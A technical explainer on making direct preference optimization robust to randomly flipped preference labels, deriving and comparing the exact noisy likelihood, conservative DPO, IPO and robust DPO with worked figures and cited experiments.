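# Robust direct preference optimization with a known rate of flipped labels

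## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and the random-flip model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label on each pair marking the better response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly on it. DPO replaces both stages with a single logistic loss that treats every label as correct. Because annotators make mistakes, one family of corrections assumes that each label was flipped with a known probability and builds that probability into the loss.

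### How a preference pair comes about

The manual for Hugging Face's open-source *DPO Trainer* gives a minimal example of a preference pair, with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response "blue" and the rejected response "green". Real pairs are longer and rarely so clear. Usually, developers take a model they have already fine-tuned on demonstrations (the supervised fine-tuned, or SFT, model), sample two responses to each prompt and ask human labellers which they prefer. Sometimes a second language model labels the pairs instead, using a written rubric.

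Many developers reuse public preference data instead of collecting their own. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset holds about 169,000 human-labelled dialogue pairs, according to *TPMM-DPO* (2026). Another common source, UltraFeedback, has four responses to each prompt from a range of language models, so one prompt can yield several pairs. In the basic format, a pair has three fields (prompt, chosen, rejected), none of which records how sure the annotator was.

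To learn from such data one needs a model of how annotators choose. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a hidden reward r and lets the annotator prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability

p = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change them.

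### The margin and the loss

DPO never computes r separately. It starts from the goal of ordinary human-feedback training, which is to earn high reward without drifting far from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. A coefficient β sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. The reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the optimal model and its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains, with the model in training put in the place of the optimal one, is the margin:

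z = β × [log-ratio of the chosen response − log-ratio of the rejected response]

where each log-ratio compares the trained model with the reference model. A positive margin means that the model agrees with the label. By Bradley-Terry the model gives the recorded label a probability of σ(z), and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

l(z) = −log σ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)).

Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, writes the whole loss in four lines of code, three of which are subtractions.

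Suppose β is 0.1, the default in Hugging Face's implementation. When training starts, the model and its reference are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Some steps later, the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 4 and the rejected response's has fallen by 6. The margin is 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1, the model's probability for the label is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the dataset had recorded the opposite label, the margin would be −1 and the loss 1.31. The loss depends only on the margin, so it would also be 0.31 if both log-probabilities had fallen, the chosen one by 2 and the rejected one by 12. Lambert lists this among DPO's risks.

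During training, each pair moves the model towards its recorded label in proportion to σ(−z), the gradient weight. In the example, the weight is 0.27 for the label as recorded and 0.73 for the opposite label. Pairs therefore get the most weight when the model's current ordering most strongly disagrees with the recorded label. Rafailov and colleagues intended this, and they found that a version without the weighting could make the model degenerate. However, the loss cannot distinguish a wrong label from a mistake by the model.

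### Close calls and flips

A label can favor the lower-reward response without being an error. If two responses differ in reward by only 0.2, the Bradley-Terry model gives the worse one a 45% chance of being preferred. DPO needs no correction for these close calls, because its loss is the negative log-likelihood of choices under this model, and a near-even split of labels implies that the rewards are close. A flip, in contrast, reverses the recorded label after the annotator has formed a preference, whether the choice was easy or hard. It might come from a slip of the finger or a script that swaps two columns.

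*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning robot and locomotion tasks from preferences, includes a simulated annotator that draws a choice from the Bradley-Terry model, then records the opposite with probability ε. Setting ε to zero leaves only the Bradley-Terry noise, and making the choice deterministic leaves only the flips. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses both of these annotators and explains that Bradley-Terry noise falls mainly on close comparisons, whereas flips affect easy and hard pairs alike and add labels "that no reward function can explain". Its experiments don't clearly show which type of noise does more damage. On a button-pressing task, the baseline learners succeeded 72% of the time with Bradley-Terry noise and 16% of the time with 10% flips, but the two results come from different base algorithms and training lengths.

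*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) makes a similar distinction between mislabelled and uncertain data. In uncertain data, the annotator chooses the first response with probability σ((r₁ − r₂)/ω), so a larger ω makes the choice closer to a guess. This is still a Bradley-Terry model with every reward divided by ω, so DPO can fit it by learning smaller rewards. DPO cannot account for flipped labels in this way, and explaining why requires the formula below.

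The distinction between flipped labels and ambiguous pairs is easily lost in the literature on corrections. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) describes noisy pairs as "incorrect and ambiguous", but its noise model contains only flips. Ambiguity enters its analysis through the Bradley-Terry model, as in plain DPO. *PLC-DPO* (2026), by contrast, puts near-ties in a separate category from clean and flipped labels.

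### Uniform flips

The flip model of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues is the simplest available. Every clean label reverses with the same probability ε, the flip rate, independently of all the others and whatever the prompt, the responses or the annotator. I.e., the flips are uniform. (Flips are pair-dependent if their probability varies with any of those things.)

Let p be the clean probability that the annotator prefers response 1. There are two ways for the dataset to show response 1 as the winner. Either the annotator chose it and no flip followed, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or the annotator chose response 2 and a flip did follow, which has probability ε(1 − p). The observed preference probability q is their sum:

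q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives a more telling form:

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

If ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so uniform flips move q closer to one half than p but keep it on the same side.

| Reward difference | Clean p | q at ε = 0.1 | q at ε = 0.2 | q at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
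| 1 | 0.731 | 0.685 | 0.639 | 0.546 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.862 | 0.772 | 0.591 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.799 | 0.600 |

Requiring ε < ½ is less restrictive than it may seem, because it only assumes that labels are right more often than wrong. Experimenters who flip labels on purpose can choose any rate, and the setup in *TPMM-DPO* allows rates up to 1. Labels are random at ε = ½, but at ε = 1 every label is wrong, and the data are as informative as clean data to anyone who knows this.

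The table also shows that random flips can produce label probabilities that no reward function can explain under Bradley-Terry. Take three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, where A's reward is 3 higher than B's and B's is 3 higher than C's. With 10% flips, A beats B with probability 0.862, or log-odds of 1.8, and B beats C with the same probability. Bradley-Terry log-odds are reward differences, so they add, and A should beat C with log-odds of about 3.7. But the observed probability is 0.898, or log-odds of 2.2, so no assignment of rewards reproduces all three probabilities. The mismatch arises because flips cap every preference probability at 1 − ε, while Bradley-Terry allows probabilities arbitrarily close to 1.

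### Why flips still do harm

If flips never reverse a preference on average, plain DPO with enough data still learns the direction of each preference, but not its strength. With unlimited data and complete freedom to set each margin, the average loss is lowest where σ(z) equals q instead of the intended p. This shift follows from the gradient weights. At a margin of 3, a label that contradicts the model has twenty times the weight of a label that agrees with it (0.953 against 0.047). On clean Bradley-Terry data with a true reward difference of 3, agreeing labels are twenty times as common, so the gradients balance. With 10% flips, nearly 14 labels in 100 contradict the model, and the margin falls to 1.8. However large the true difference, the margin cannot settle above log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 at a flip rate of 10% and 0.4 at 40%. Since margins measure movement away from the reference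 model, the trained model stays closer to the reference than it would with clean labels.

Flips also increase the number of labels needed. They shrink the distance between q and one half by the factor 1 − 2ε, while the random scatter in a sample of labels stays about the same. Detecting a weak preference as reliably as with clean labels therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels: about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, and 25 times at 40%. Im and Li derive the same dependence for uncorrected losses, including DPO, after a limited number of training steps. Their result assumes that the model's internal representations of the examples cluster around two directions, one for each preferred answer. If the clusters are tight and far apart and the sample is large, the share of new pairs that the model orders wrongly stays near zero until the flip rate is close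 to one half, but accuracy falls at much lower flip rates if the clusters overlap.

They checked this by training Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, on sets of statements about an AI's dispositions. Accuracy held up to higher flip rates on the better-separated set ("willingness to make acausal trades") than on the other ("desire to remove safety precautions"). This is decent evidence that plain DPO can tolerate a fair number of flips on easy data, but it provides little information about shrunken margins, because their accuracy measure depends only on whether each margin has the right sign.

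Large models can also memorise flipped labels. The argument about averages assumes that many labels bear on each preference, so that the correct ones outweigh the flipped ones. But a dataset often has only one label for a given pair, and a large model has enough parameters to learn that pair individually. Because the loss l(z) keeps falling as z grows, with no minimum at any finite margin, continued training can keep pushing the margin of a flipped pair further in the wrong direction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, describes this as overfitting to noise. Shrinkage makes margins too small, while memorisation makes them too large and sometimes backwards. Which effect dominates presumably depends on how long one trains and how much similar pairs constrain each other.

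Whatever their causes, flipped labels measurably worsen the results of plain DPO. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2 large, to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear reward gap and then flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, plain DPO reached a mean reward of 0.88, compared with 0.99 on the unflipped data. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), raising the share of flipped labels from zero to 40% lowered plain DPO's win rate over the SFT model by 16 to 19 percentage points in each of four comparisons. The lowest resulting win rate was 54.5%, which is barely better than the SFT model without preference training.

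Three corrections use the flip model to repair the loss. The exact noisy likelihood uses the negative log-probability of the recorded label, with q in place of p. Conservative DPO (cDPO) averages the loss on the recorded label and the loss on its reverse, with weights 1 − ε and ε. Robust DPO (rDPO) instead subtracts a multiple of the reversed-label loss, so that the average over random flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels. All three need the flip rate as an input, and a single recorded pair doesn't show whether it was flipped. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the learner knows ε, and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. In Hugging Face's implementation of rDPO, the user sets the rate to a number from 0 up to, but not including, 0.5. This assumed rate, e, may not be close to the true ε.

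## The exact noisy likelihood and conservative DPO

If labels flip with a known probability, the most direct fix is to change what the model predicts. The exact noisy likelihood, also called forward correction, keeps σ(z) as the model of the annotator but uses the probability of the recorded label, accounting for possible flips. For now, we take the assumed rate e to be correct, so ε denotes both the assumed and true rates.

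### From the flip model to a loss

Putting σ(z) in place of p in the formula for the observed preference probability gives the model's probability for the recorded label, ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z). The loss is its negative logarithm:

L(z) = −log[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)].

With ε = 0 this is the DPO loss. When ε is positive, the bracket cannot fall below ε however low the margin, so the loss never exceeds −log ε, which is 2.30 at a flip rate of 10%. At that rate, a pair with a margin of −6 has an exact loss of 2.28, while its DPO loss is 6.00 and grows by about 1 for each unit the margin falls further. The exact loss also cannot fall below −log(1 − ε), or 0.11 at the same rate, because some chance of a flip remains however high the margin.

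Since the loss levels off, its gradient must fade. Differentiating gives a gradient weight of

(1 − 2ε)σ(z)σ(−z) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)],

which is easier to read with Bayes' rule. Let c be the probability that the recorded label is genuine, given the model's current margin:

c = (1 − ε)σ(z) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)].

The gradient weight is c × σ(−z) − (1 − c) × σ(z). The first term is DPO's push towards the recorded label, scaled by the chance that the label is genuine, and the second is DPO's push towards the reversed label, scaled by the chance of a flip. The difference simplifies to c − σ(z).

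With a margin of −3 and a flip rate of 10%, the annotator has only a 5% chance of preferring the recorded winner under the model, so the probability that the label was flipped is 69%. The weight is 0.26, compared with 0.95 in plain DPO. At a margin of −6, the probability of a flip rises to 98% and the weight falls to 0.02.

The weight peaks at a margin of −½ log((1 − ε)/ε), which is −1.10 at a flip rate of 10%. The loss is convex above that margin and concave below it, whereas the DPO loss is convex everywhere. Any non-constant loss that is bounded above must be non-convex somewhere, because a convex function that is bounded above on the whole real line is constant.

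A correct label on a pair the model has badly wrong looks just like a flipped label on a pair the model has right, so the exact likelihood discounts both. Training starts on the convex side, since all margins are zero at first, and the weight there is 0.4 at a flip rate of 10%, compared with 0.5 in plain DPO. But this discounting could be a problem in practice if flipped labels on similar prompts drag a correctly labelled pair down to a margin of −6 early on, because the correct label would then have almost no weight to bring the margin back up.

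### Where the formula comes from

John Copas studied this formula in 1988, long before DPO, for binary regression on contaminated data, where a small share of the yes-or-no outcomes are flipped. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, cite his paper among work on logistic models designed to withstand misclassification. They also place the exact likelihood in a wider family, in which each comparison has a reliability w, the probability that its label matches the true preference. The loss above is the case where every comparison has w = 1 − ε.

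Giving each annotator a separate w yields Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013 for ranking items from crowdsourced comparisons. An annotator with w = 1 never errs, one with w = ½ is guessing, and one with w = 0 always reports the reverse, which is just as informative once the model has learned that annotator's w. Negating every reward difference and replacing every w with 1 − w leaves the likelihood unchanged, so one cannot tell from the data alone whether most annotators are honest or contrary. Luo and colleagues note the same symmetry in their method and break it by starting from an ordinary DPO fit, which assumes that most labels are right. A fixed flip rate avoids the ambiguity because setting ε below one half makes the same assumption.

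The formula also appears in one of the founding papers of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking contractors which of two clips, each one to two seconds long, showed better behavior. They fitted a reward model to the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, but assumed a 10% chance that the contractor answered uniformly at random. A random answer matches the real preference half of the time, so this is a flip rate of 5%, not 10%:

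0.9p + 0.1 × ½ = 0.05 + 0.9p.

They reasoned that people make errors at a constant rate, however large the difference in reward. Under Bradley-Terry alone, the error rate shrinks as the difference grows, and at a difference of 6 the worse clip wins only about once in 400 comparisons. The contractors took three to five seconds over an average query, and it's hard to believe that they erred so rarely. With a flip rate of 5%, the predicted probability never exceeds 95%, and the loss on a single answer never exceeds −log 0.05, or 3.0. Christiano and colleagues list this among several modifications that helped in early experiments. They assumed the 10% rather than estimating it from the contractors' answers.

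The formula carries over from their reward model to DPO unchanged, because it needs only a predicted preference probability.

### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, one of the authors of the DPO paper, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a note in 2023. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive it from the exact likelihood by Jensen's inequality. The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The model's probability for the recorded label is an average of σ(z) and σ(−z), with weights 1 − ε and ε. Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

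−log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)] ≤ (1 − ε)l(z) + εl(−z),

where l is the DPO loss. The right-hand side is the cDPO loss. It equals the exact loss when the margin is zero and exceeds it everywhere else, provided that ε lies strictly between zero and one half.

The exact loss takes one logistic function and one logarithm per pair, so the usual reason for minimising an upper bound, that the original quantity is too hard to compute, doesn't apply here. The inequality relates the two losses but is not a reason to prefer the looser one.

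Label smoothing is a better motivation for cDPO. In ordinary classification, it replaces a hard target, which puts probability 1 on the recorded class, with a softer one that leaves some probability for the other classes, to discourage extreme confidence. cDPO does the same to preference labels, giving the recorded winner a target of 1 − ε and the recorded loser ε. Christiano and colleagues had already used a soft target for ties in their 2017 reward model, putting half of the weight on each clip when a contractor marked two as equally good. As Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model with exactly the cDPO loss and found that it did better than the usual loss on noisy data.

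Smoothing rates follow different conventions, so one should check which applies. Classifiers usually spread the smoothed probability evenly over all classes, including the recorded one, so with two classes a rate of 0.1 moves only 0.05 to the other class. Similarly, a random answer flips a binary label only half the time. In DPO software, the rate is the full weight on the reversed label. For example, PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.dpo* multiplies the reversed-label loss by `label_smoothing` and the recorded-label loss by one minus `label_smoothing`. The default is zero, which gives plain DPO.

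The two terms collapse into something simpler. Reversing a label changes the sign of the margin, and l(−z) = l(z) + z, so

(1 − ε)l(z) + εl(−z) = l(z) + εz.

cDPO is therefore the DPO loss plus a fixed charge of ε for every unit of margin. On a pair with a small margin, the DPO term falls faster than the charge rises, and the pair pushes the model towards the recorded label. The gradient weight is σ(−z) − ε, i.e. DPO's weight minus a constant. It reaches zero when σ(z) = 1 − ε, at a target margin of

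z = log((1 − ε)/ε),

which is 2.20 at ε = 0.1 and 1.39 at ε = 0.2. Beyond the target the weight is negative, and the pair pulls the margin back. Plain DPO has no such stopping point, and neither does the exact likelihood, whose loss on a single label keeps creeping down towards its floor.

The losses at a flip rate of 10% show how differently the corrections behave on either side:

| Margin z | DPO | Exact noisy likelihood | cDPO |
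|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 6.00 | 2.28 | 5.40 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 1.98 | 2.75 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

When the model strongly disagrees with a pair's label, cDPO stays close to plain DPO. Its gradient weight at a margin of −6 is 0.90, compared with 0.02 for the exact likelihood, so if that label is flipped, cDPO corrects very little of the damage. cDPO mainly affects large positive margins, where its loss rises again while the exact loss is flat. With β at 0.1, its target margin of 2.2 lets the log-probability gap between the two responses widen by 22 relative to the reference model. The target restricts only this gap, so both responses can still become less likely during training.

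### The comparison with IPO

Mitchell's note also relates cDPO to IPO (identity preference optimization), another successor to DPO with a finite target. IPO addresses a form of overfitting that needs no flipped labels at all. If every label on a pair agrees, DPO's best margin is infinite, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model no longer holds the model back, whatever the value of β. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. Written in terms of the DPO margin, it is

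(z − ½)² / β².

Every pair thus has a target of z = ½. Since z includes the factor β, the log-ratios of the two responses should differ by 1/(2β), or 5 when β is 0.1. Setting cDPO's target equal to one half gives ε = σ(−½), about 0.38. IPO therefore stops at the same point as cDPO with an assumed flip rate of 38%, which is much more cautious than anyone would choose to be for data with a few careless annotators.

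IPO resembles cDPO only in its target margin. The gradient of IPO's squared error grows without limit as a pair's margin moves away from the target, so a pair at a margin of −6 has 13 times the gradient weight of a pair at zero. For cDPO with ε = 0.38, the ratio is about 5, and the weight can never exceed 0.62. A flipped label that contradicts a confident model is therefore more disruptive under IPO.

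On the other hand, IPO responds more simply to uniform flips when each preference has many labels. Balancing the squared errors for agreeing and contradicting labels gives a margin of q − ½, which equals (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). Flips therefore shrink every IPO margin by a factor of 1 − 2ε, and multiplying β by the same factor would restore the intended log-ratios exactly, at least with unlimited data and complete freedom to set each margin. No single change to β can do this for DPO or cDPO.

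The comparison holds for the published formula but not necessarily for the software. According to an earlier version of Hugging Face's manual, its IPO loss averages the log-likelihood over a response's tokens, while its DPO loss sums it. The finite target then applies to a per-token average, so the match with a flip rate of 0.38 no longer applies.

### Where each loss settles

Suppose that annotators prefer one response to another with probability p = 0.9, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.20, and that 20% of the labels flip. The observed probability is then q = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. Suppose also that labels are unlimited and the model can give this pair any margin.

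Plain DPO fits σ(z) to the observed labels and settles at 0.74. The exact likelihood instead fits the noisy prediction 0.2 + 0.6σ(z) to those labels. This prediction equals 0.74 when σ(z) = 0.9, so the exact likelihood recovers the clean preference.

cDPO converges to the average of its smoothed targets. With probability 0.74 the label favors the better response, and smoothing sets the target to 0.8. Otherwise the target is 0.2. The average is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644, which is further from the true preference probability than what DPO learns without any correction. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) proves more generally that if labels favor a response with probability q and the smoothing rate is α, the loss has a unique minimum at q + α − 2qα.

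The next table repeats the calculation for a nearly even preference and a near-certain one, again with 20% flips. The resulting margins are in brackets.

| Clean preference p | DPO | cDPO | Exact noisy likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.560 (0.24) | 0.536 (0.14) | 0.600 (0.41) |
| 0.90 | 0.740 (1.05) | 0.644 (0.59) | 0.900 (2.20) |
| 0.99 | 0.794 (1.35) | 0.676 (0.74) | 0.990 (4.60) |

Smoothing a label has the same average effect on the DPO loss as flipping it at random. If no labels in the example had been flipped, cDPO with a rate of 0.2 would have settled at 0.74, the same value plain DPO reaches on the noisy data. When the data already contain flips, smoothing has the average effect of a second round of flipping. Each round multiplies the probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε. Undoing the flips requires an adjustment in the opposite direction, so rDPO subtracts the reversed-label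 loss where cDPO adds it.

So cDPO limits overconfidence but does not recover clean preferences. It does keep every preference on the correct side of one half, and stronger preferences still get larger margins. Developers who mainly want the model to rank responses correctly may not mind the shrinkage. They can also offset some of it by lowering β. At this flip rate, cDPO's margins for close calls are about 36% of the clean ones, so cutting β to 36% of its former value restores the intended log-ratios for them. For the preference at p = 0.9, the same cut brings the log-ratio to only three quarters of its intended value.

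Ray Chowdhury and colleagues criticise both the exact likelihood and cDPO as biased, meaning that the average of either loss over the random flips differs from the DPO loss on the clean label. This is true, but a biased loss can still have its minimum in the right place. They add that flips change the log-odds of the predicted preference. In the exact likelihood, though, the changed log-odds are those of the recorded label, and z still gives the clean log-odds. With enough data, the exact likelihood leads to the right answer despite its bias, but cDPO does not.

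### Why use cDPO anyway

The exact likelihood works less well with few labels than with unlimited labels. Suppose there are only ten labels for the preference with p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2. The predicted probability of a favorable label cannot exceed 0.8, so if eight or more labels favor the better response, the exact likelihood has no finite best margin and training keeps increasing the margin. This happens in about half of all such samples. Plain DPO has the same problem only when all ten labels agree, which happens about 5% of the time. cDPO always has a finite best margin, which is 0.75 for eight favorable labels and 1.39 for ten.

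When each pair has a single label, no finite margin maximises the exact likelihood for an individual pair, so the exact likelihood protects against memorising flipped labels no better than plain DPO. cDPO limits how wrong the model ends up on a flipped pair it memorises, but does not correct the error.

There is also a statistical argument for smoothing that doesn't depend on flipped labels. Huang and colleagues treat the gradient from one label as an estimate of the average gradient over all annotators. Without smoothing, this estimate is unbiased but has high variance. Smoothing lowers the variance but adds bias, until at a rate of one half the estimate no longer depends on the label. If a fraction p of annotators prefer one response, the rate that minimizes squared error is 2p(1 − p). When p is 0.9, this rate is 0.18, so labels of 1 and 0 become 0.82 and 0.18, and their mean squared distance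 from 0.9 falls from 0.090 to 0.058.

This supports smoothing in general more than it supports cDPO's constant rate. The best rate depends on how divided annotators are over each pair. It drops quickly when several labels bear on the same preference, because averaging removes the variation but not the bias. With ten labels at p = 0.9, the best rate is about 0.03. In simulations of logistic regression, Huang and colleagues found that smoothing each example by the smaller of p and 1 − p gave a lower average test loss than no smoothing, including in cases with 500 parameters and only 1,000 training examples. They calculated those rates from the true probabilities, which are unknown for real preference data. Their practical method estimates a rate from how often the model's past predictions disagreed with the labels.

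cDPO also keeps its pull on pairs that the model has wrong. Where the exact likelihood treats strong disagreement as a sign of a flip, cDPO continues to correct the model at nearly full strength. This is the better behavior if the labels are mostly good and the model is at fault, as may well be the case early in training or on an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

These arguments suggest treating cDPO's ε as a limit on confidence, set using results on held-out data, rather than as an estimate of the flip rate. The PyTorch documentation describes the setting as "encoding uncertainty about the labels", which fits what the loss does. The earlier Hugging Face manual instead describes it as the probability that labels are noisy, and uses the same setting for rDPO, with a separate option to choose the loss. The list of losses in the August 2026 Hugging Face manual mentions the setting as a flip probability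 under rDPO and has no entry for cDPO. Copying a rate from one loss to the other reverses the direction of the adjustment. In the example with p = 0.9 and 20% flips, a rate of 0.2 moves the preference probability from 0.74 down to 0.644 under cDPO and up to 0.9 under rDPO.

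## The unbiased loss: derivation, gradients and failure to level off

Robust DPO (rDPO) comes from earlier work on classification with wrong labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) showed how to alter a loss so that its average over random label flips equals the original loss on the clean label. The rDPO paper, which Natarajan co-authored, applies the same construction to preferences. As before, we assume for now that the user knows the flip rate.

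### Solving for the loss

The 2013 paper has two classes, +1 and −1, and a model that outputs a score t. A clean label of +1 flips with probability ρ₊, and a clean label of −1 flips with probability ρ₋. Let ℓ(t, y) be the original loss and m(t, y) the modified one. The learner sees only the recorded label, so m must have the right average whichever clean label lies behind it:

(1 − ρ₊) m(t, +1) + ρ₊ m(t, −1) = ℓ(t, +1)

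(1 − ρ₋) m(t, −1) + ρ₋ m(t, +1) = ℓ(t, −1)

For a fixed score, these are two linear equations in two unknowns. Multiplying the first by 1 − ρ₋ and the second by ρ₊, then subtracting, eliminates m(t, −1) and leaves

m(t, +1) = [(1 − ρ₋) ℓ(t, +1) − ρ₊ ℓ(t, −1)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

The formula for m(t, −1) is the same with the signs swapped. The equations have a unique solution unless the two flip rates add up to 1, when the recorded label gives no information about the clean one. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extends the method to any number of classes by inverting the matrix of flip probabilities. This is called backward correction because it takes the loss "one step back" through the noise process.

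Preferences need only one flip rate, ε, and reversing a label changes the sign of the margin. With the DPO loss l(z) in place of ℓ, the solution is the rDPO loss of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues:

R(z) = [(1 − ε) l(z) − ε l(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

To check that it is unbiased, take a pair whose clean label has margin z. The recorded label is genuine with probability 1 − ε, which gives a loss of R(z), and flipped with probability ε, which gives R(−z). The average is

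(1 − ε) R(z) + ε R(−z)

= {(1 − ε)[(1 − ε) l(z) − ε l(−z)] + ε[(1 − ε) l(−z) − ε l(z)]} / (1 − 2ε)

= [(1 − ε)² − ε²] l(z) / (1 − 2ε)

= l(z).

The l(−z) terms cancel in the third line, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. For example, with a flip rate of 20% and a margin of 2, the loss is −0.54 if the label is genuine and 2.79 if it was flipped. The average of these, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, is 0.13, which is the DPO loss at a margin of 2.

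Natarajan and colleagues state their result for bounded losses, and the logistic loss is unbounded. The calculation above still holds because it averages over only two outcomes. Boundedness matters for estimating how close the average loss over a finite dataset is to its expected value.

Because the identity holds at every margin, the expected rDPO loss of any fixed model on flipped labels equals its expected DPO loss on clean ones, even if the model cannot represent the annotators' preferences. Maximizing the exact noisy likelihood also recovers the clean preferences if the model can represent them, but otherwise it generally produces a different model from the one DPO would produce on clean labels.

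### Label smoothing with the sign reversed

Since l(−z) = l(z) + z, the rDPO loss simplifies to

R(z) = l(z) − εz / (1 − 2ε).

cDPO's loss is l(z) + εz. So cDPO charges for each unit of margin and rDPO pays for it. At a flip rate of 20%, the charge is 0.20 per unit and the payment 0.33.

cDPO and rDPO are both logistic losses with altered targets. cDPO gives the recorded winner a target of 1 − ε. rDPO divides this by 1 − 2ε, which always raises it above 1, and gives the recorded loser −ε/(1 − 2ε). At a flip rate of 20%, the rDPO targets are 1.33 and −0.33. Although neither is a valid probability, their average over the noisy labels equals the clean preference probability. In the earlier example, annotators prefer one response with probability 0.9, and flips reduce the share of labels favoring it to 0.74. The average rDPO target for that response is 0.74 × 1.33 − 0.26 × 0.33 = 0.9, so with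 unlimited labels rDPO settles at the clean preference, as the exact likelihood does.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, call this negative label smoothing. Their smoothing rate r follows the classifier convention, so the other label receives r/2. In these units, cDPO has r = 2ε and rDPO has r = −2ε/(1 − 2ε), which is −0.25 at a flip rate of 10%, −0.67 at 20% and −4 at 40%. They also derive when each sign is best. If r* is the best smoothing rate on clean data, the best rate on data with uniform flips is

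r = (r* − 2ε) / (1 − 2ε).

Random flips already smooth the labels on average, so one should add smoothing only if the flips smooth less than the clean data would need, and remove some if they smooth more. When clean data need no smoothing, the formula gives rDPO. But the derivation replaces the random flips with their average effect, which is least realistic when each pair has a single label.

Experiments on classifiers support both signs. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, corrupted 20% of the training labels of image datasets and compared smoothing with forward correction (the exact likelihood) and backward correction. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, they reported these accuracies for corrections at about half the theoretically right strength:

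| Training loss | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 57.1% |
| Label smoothing | 60.7% |
| Forward correction | 61.3% |
| Backward correction | 53.9% |

Backward correction overtook the uncorrected loss only at higher strengths. The benefit of smoothing is hard to explain with a theory based only on averages, under which smoothing should make matters worse. Results on the corrupted training images suggest that smoothing helped by reducing memorisation. Without smoothing, the network gave 40% of these images their true label and 18% the wrong label recorded in the dataset. With smoothing at a strength of 0.2, the figures were 53% and 8%.

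Wei and colleagues found that the better sign for smoothing depended on the amount of noise. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, strong smoothing of either sign raised accuracy from 85% to 89% at 20% noise. At 60% noise, strong positive smoothing lowered accuracy from 75% to 73%, while strong negative smoothing raised it to 77%. For each smoothing rate, they reported the better result of training directly and training from a warmed-up model, which may overstate how well smoothing works at rates where training is less reliable.

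Their formula predicts the best rate poorly. On Splice, a small two-class dataset, moderately negative rates were already the best at 10% flips. The best rate on clean data, r*, was 0.8, and with that value the formula favours negative rates only above 40% flips. At 40% flips, the best rate was −8, the most extreme they tried. However, results with non-negative rates differed by at most 0.4 percentage points on clean data, so r* is uncertain.

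In preference training, rDPO corrects the shrinking of margins caused by flipped labels, while cDPO limits memorisation but shrinks margins further. This would explain why either negative or positive smoothing can perform better in experiments. Neither is a strong defence against heavy noise. In a comparison by Wei and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 60% noise, negative smoothing reached 78% accuracy, and early-learning regularisation, which keeps a network close to its earlier predictions, reached 89%.

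### How hard each label pushes

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO's gradient weight is DPO's plus a constant:

σ(−z) + ε / (1 − 2ε).

The constant is 0.125 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.33 at 20% and 2 at 40%. The weights at 20%, with those of the other losses, are:

| Margin z | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Exact noisy likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
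| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

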